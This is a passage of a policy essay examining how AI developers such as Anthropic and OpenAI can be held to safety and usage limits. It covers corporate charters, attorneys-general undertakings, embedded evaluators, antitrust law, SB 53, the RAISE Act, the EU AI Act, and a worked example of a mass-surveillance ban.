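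Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote their jointly held share. They cannot use it to elect the trust's directors. Mowshowitz explains that employees have a separate class of share for special matters, with votes almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that once most of the founders have left and their share is gone, the board will divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms. This will slow a hostile takeover.

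These arrangements protect Anthropic against one source of competitive pressure, investors who want it to sell whatever its rivals sell. They do much less to restrain the founders, who as managers feel the pressure from rivals directly. The prospectus lists no use or customer that the company must refuse. Whether Anthropic keeps its ban on mass surveillance therefore depends on what the founders want and whether the trust's directors would oppose them.

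The change in who can sue looks large. A 2 per cent stake in Anthropic would have been worth $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that investors expected in October. About 24,100 shares, worth $2 million at the $83 offer price given by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, are now enough to sue. But a court will still defer to the directors' judgement, and an investor who thinks Anthropic turns away too much business can sue as easily as one who thinks it turns away too little.

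### OpenAI's undertakings to two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which gave public officials power over it that they lack over Anthropic. State attorneys general supervise charitable assets, so when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation in October 2025, it needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California. They agreed not to oppose the plan in return for commitments from the company.

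Under OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

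On paper, OpenAI's arrangement is stronger than anything at Anthropic, because the safety committee can stop a release and elected officials can object if OpenAI tries to abolish that power. But the foundation's stake in the company was worth around $130 billion, so it benefits financially when OpenAI sells more. The foundation's board also overlaps heavily with the company's. The undertakings required only two foundation directors, one of them the chair of the safety committee, to stay off the company's board.

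Formal powers may fail in a crisis. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its full legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A committee that halted a valuable release would have to withstand the same kind of revolt.

The undertakings may also not cover deployment scope. A government's use of a model to watch its own citizens may not be the kind of safety or security problem that OpenAI's committee was set up to handle. The committee could interpret its authority broadly but is not obliged to.

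### Evaluators inside the company

If managers can break a limit in secret, someone with access inside the company needs to check that they keep it. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give embedded evaluators this kind of access. Amodei wrote in November that they had started work, and Altman had promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Such evaluators could check whether a company follows its published policies, which outsiders otherwise have to take on trust. They could examine the records of Anthropic's new 14-day wait to see which staff used a model and for what, or compare a list of government customers with the usage policy. But each company currently decides which evaluators to admit, can end the arrangement, and does not have to act on their findings. If a contract also stops evaluators from publishing, they may detect a breach that nobody else learns about.

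Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, modeled on bank supervision, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. This is a clear improvement on a voluntary scheme because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. However, after the 2008 financial crisis, a review that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned from Columbia professor David Beim found that its supervisors had become too deferential to the banks they watched.

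On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on risk. The signatories include most of the leading American developers. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Signing also required so little of the companies that it hardly helps distinguish those likely to keep their commitments from those that aren't.

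### Joint promises and antitrust law

*The Enlightened Absolutists* suggests that Anthropic could promise to accept outside review, with power to halt its work, once OpenAI and Google DeepMind accept the same. No developer would be bound before the others, so none would lose ground by signing early. But a single holdout can keep the promise from ever taking effect. If each of five rivals has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, all five will agree only about a third of the time. If the promise takes effect once four have agreed, the chance rises to nearly three-quarters, but one developer may then remain free to take the customers whom the others refuse.

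American competition law makes agreements between AI developers riskier. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, and an agreement to delay new models or refuse a class of customer could look like an agreement to restrict output. The developers' good intentions may not protect them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings, because that defence rested on competition itself being harmful.

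Even a public offer can lead to antitrust action. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, because its managers had used a call with investors to propose ending a price war with its only rival. A promise about safety is much more sympathetic than one about prices, but a company's lawyers would still see a similar legal risk.

Agreements to share test methods or incident reports carry less antitrust risk, since each company still decides what to sell. Developers can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan. The surest solution is a law that imposes the limit on all of them, because companies that obey the same statute have not made an agreement.

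### Laws that hold developers to their own policies

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. This requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report serious incidents to the state and may not make false statements about how they follow their framework. The law also protects employees who report dangers, which improves the chance that someone will notice a breach.

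New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows much the same plan. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban. In December 2026 Congress was still arguing over whether federal law should override such state laws.

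Both states make voluntary promises legally binding, but each developer still writes most of its own promise. Suppose a cautious developer promises not to release any model that scores above 20 per cent on a test of its ability to help with biological weapons, while a careless one promises to "take appropriate measures". If both then release models that score 25 per cent, only the cautious developer has broken the law.

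The selection problem therefore remains. A developer's record of compliance depends on how strict a framework it chose, and the developers that least need limits can most easily accept strict ones. The law may even weaken frameworks, because a company's lawyers will advise it not to promise more than it must. A strict framework becomes a more believable signal of caution once breaking it is illegal, and the states can compare the published texts. But this kind of screening doesn't restrain a developer that writes a weak framework.

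Developers can also still amend their commitments easily. Under SB 53, a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need the state's permission. In terms of the earlier model, the law raises the penalty for open breach but leaves amendment almost as easy as before, so a developer that wants to escape a commitment will amend it.

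A developer that writes its own safety rules can also avoid them by interpreting ambiguous wording in its favor. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model with advanced hacking abilities, without safeguards that the company's framework seemed to require. OpenAI answered that those safeguards applied only if the model could also act on its own for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

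Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $3 million for a repeated violation. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Bad publicity, or a lawsuit that cites the breach, would probably hurt a large developer more than either fine.

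Neither law does much to restrict who may use a model. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, and it excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A developer could abandon its ban on domestic surveillance without changing the framework that the law requires it to follow. In June, Amodei wrote that measures such as transparency laws "are not enough."

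### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act goes further because it lets a regulator act against a model regardless of what its developer promised. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. For Anthropic, whose revenue was about $35 billion in the year to September, the maximum would be just over $1 billion, about a thousand times California's maximum.

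These powers cover every developer that sells in the EU, including American and Chinese ones, so a company that complies does not lose European customers to a rival that refuses. Most of the leading developers meet their duties through a code of practice under which they write their own safety frameworks, so they still have some influence over what they must do. But the Commission can reject a framework it finds inadequate, a power California lacks.

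The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. This is a large gap, because the scope of deployment is most contentious in these areas. Outside those uses, the Act bans some kinds of surveillance, such as building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet.

### Two proposals on one day

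On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed a federal law, and a few hours later Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed common limits for the industry. Neither proposal had become law by 1 December.

Amodei wants frontier companies to assess the risks of each new model when they start training it or using it internally, and again before they release it. Diario TI reports that regulators could block any of these steps if the danger were unacceptable. His best-known proposal would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.

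By the arithmetic used earlier for Anthropic's 14-day wait, a 90-day wait would delay research by 8 days if the new model made researchers 10 per cent faster, and by 45 days if it doubled their speed. More importantly, the 90-day wait would apply to every American frontier developer. Anthropic is willing to support 90 days in law while imposing 14 on itself, which gives a rough idea of how much competition affects what it will accept.

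Amodei also proposes that an agency set capability thresholds that no developer could pass without matching improvements in safety, but he gives no figures. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that some safety experts think the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have instead proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

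In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call for limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman described the plan as "a high-level idea", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

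OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next pieces of text. Lower is better, but scores aren't directly comparable between models that divide text into pieces differently. For example, one model might divide a passage into 100 pieces and have a perplexity of 10. A second model that predicts the whole passage equally well but divides it into 125 pieces would have a perplexity of 10 to the power of 100/125, or about 6.3, and would wrongly appear far more capable.

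A shared scoring method could fix this, but perplexity also misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that the proposal names nobody to verify the limits and sets no penalty for ignoring them. Unlike Amodei's version, which has an enforcer, the proposal relies on agreement among developers, and that agreement could expose them to antitrust claims.

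An agency enforcing legal duties on AI developers would need the capacity to do so. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised an earlier OpenAI blueprint for listing such duties without specifying what had to be in place first. An agency that cannot yet evaluate frontier models would have to rely on the developer's own tests to judge whether a model had passed a threshold.

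### Errors, incumbents and displacement

Putting a number in a statute is the easiest way to make a limit hard to change, but the number may soon be outdated. If developers need half as much computing power each year to reach a given level of ability, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in three years by one that takes about 1.25 × 10²⁵. The later model would fall below SB 53's threshold but be just as dangerous. Lawfare similarly argues that legal definitions of AI may not fit later models. An agency could update the thresholds, as Amodei proposes, but a government friendly to the industry could then loosen them.

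Strict rules may favour companies that are already ahead. An audit that costs $20 million would take less than 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue, but a fifth of the revenue of a company that earns $100 million a year. Scientific American reports that sceptics saw business strategy in Anthropic's call for a slowdown in June, which came days after the company confidentially filed for its listing. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which partly answers this objection but strengthens another, because a customer or an ambitious researcher could then move to an exempt developer.

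A national law can also push activity abroad. To address this, Amodei proposes combining it with tighter controls on chip exports and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres. These controls might preserve an American lead by denying rivals equipment, but they don't make rivals careful with the equipment they have.

*The Enlightened Absolutists* argues, more optimistically, that credible limits can help a developer compete. They might attract researchers who fear concentrated power, and England outgrew its rivals after 1688, once its kings had accepted limits. But lenders rewarded the English crown because its promise not to seize their money protected them, while a government that wants a surveillance system has no reason to reward a developer for refusing to sell it one.

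### One ban in four forms

Suppose a developer decides never to sell a model for mass domestic surveillance, which it defines as analysing the messages, movements or purchases of more than 10,000 residents without a warrant for each. A government agency offers it $500 million a year to change its mind, and a rival is ready to take the work.

| | Who can change the ban | Who can enforce it | Would outsiders see a breach? | Does it bind rivals? |
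|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Usage policy** | Managers | Mostly managers | Rarely | No |
| **Charter clause** | Directors and stockholders, plus any class of shares with a veto | Stockholders and the state's attorney general | Only if the sale becomes public | No |
| **Contract with an outside body** | Both parties together | The outside body | If it has a right to inspect | No |
| **Federal statute** | Congress and the president | Courts, and any inspector that Congress appoints | If the inspector can see secret work | Yes, within the country |

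If an AI developer's usage policy bans a particular use of its model, the managers can delete the ban and sign a deal for that use the same day. If they made the sale without deleting the ban, the Federal Trade Commission might accuse them of deceiving customers, so they would have good reason to delete it first.

A charter clause would be harder to remove. The developer could give a civil liberties group a special class of share with a veto over such sales. Delaware law does not let a company take away a class's rights without that class's consent. The developer would also have to protect the group's ownership of the share. For twenty-five years, Ben & Jerry's had an independent board with power to defend its social mission, but its new parent company removed the directors in 2025.

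If the developer ignored the clause, any stockholder could ask a Delaware court to stop the sale. The court would have less power than those that enforced charters in the nineteenth century, because a contract beyond a company's powers is no longer automatically void, and the court can set it aside only if all the parties are before the court. Bringing in the customer would be difficult if it were an intelligence agency, and a stockholder might never hear of a classified sale.

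An ordinary contract with the agency would not bind the developer, because the agency would readily waive the ban. The developer could instead promise to pay the civil liberties group $1 billion if it made a banned sale. That might not deter the developer, since three years of the agency's business would bring in $1.5 billion. The group might also fail to collect, because American courts generally refuse to enforce a payment far larger than the loss it is meant to compensate. Placing the money with an independent trustee in advance might work better, though few developers would tie up that much cash.

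Of the legal means of binding a developer, only a statute stops a rival from taking the work that the developer refuses. Its weakness is that the government it binds also interprets it, often in secret. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress let investigators collect business records that were "relevant" to a terrorism inquiry. A secret court accepted that the law could cover the phone records of nearly all Americans, and the public learned of this only when Edward Snowden leaked one of the court's orders in 2013. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had not authorised the collection, and Congress ended the programme that year.

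Before the leak, people who suspected surveillance struggled to challenge it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a case about a related programme because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their messages. A statutory ban would therefore need an inspector with access to classified work. It would also need a definition as exact as the developer's figure of 10,000 residents. The ban would have to cover both the surveillance and the sale, because an agency could otherwise download a model with published weights and run it without buying anything.
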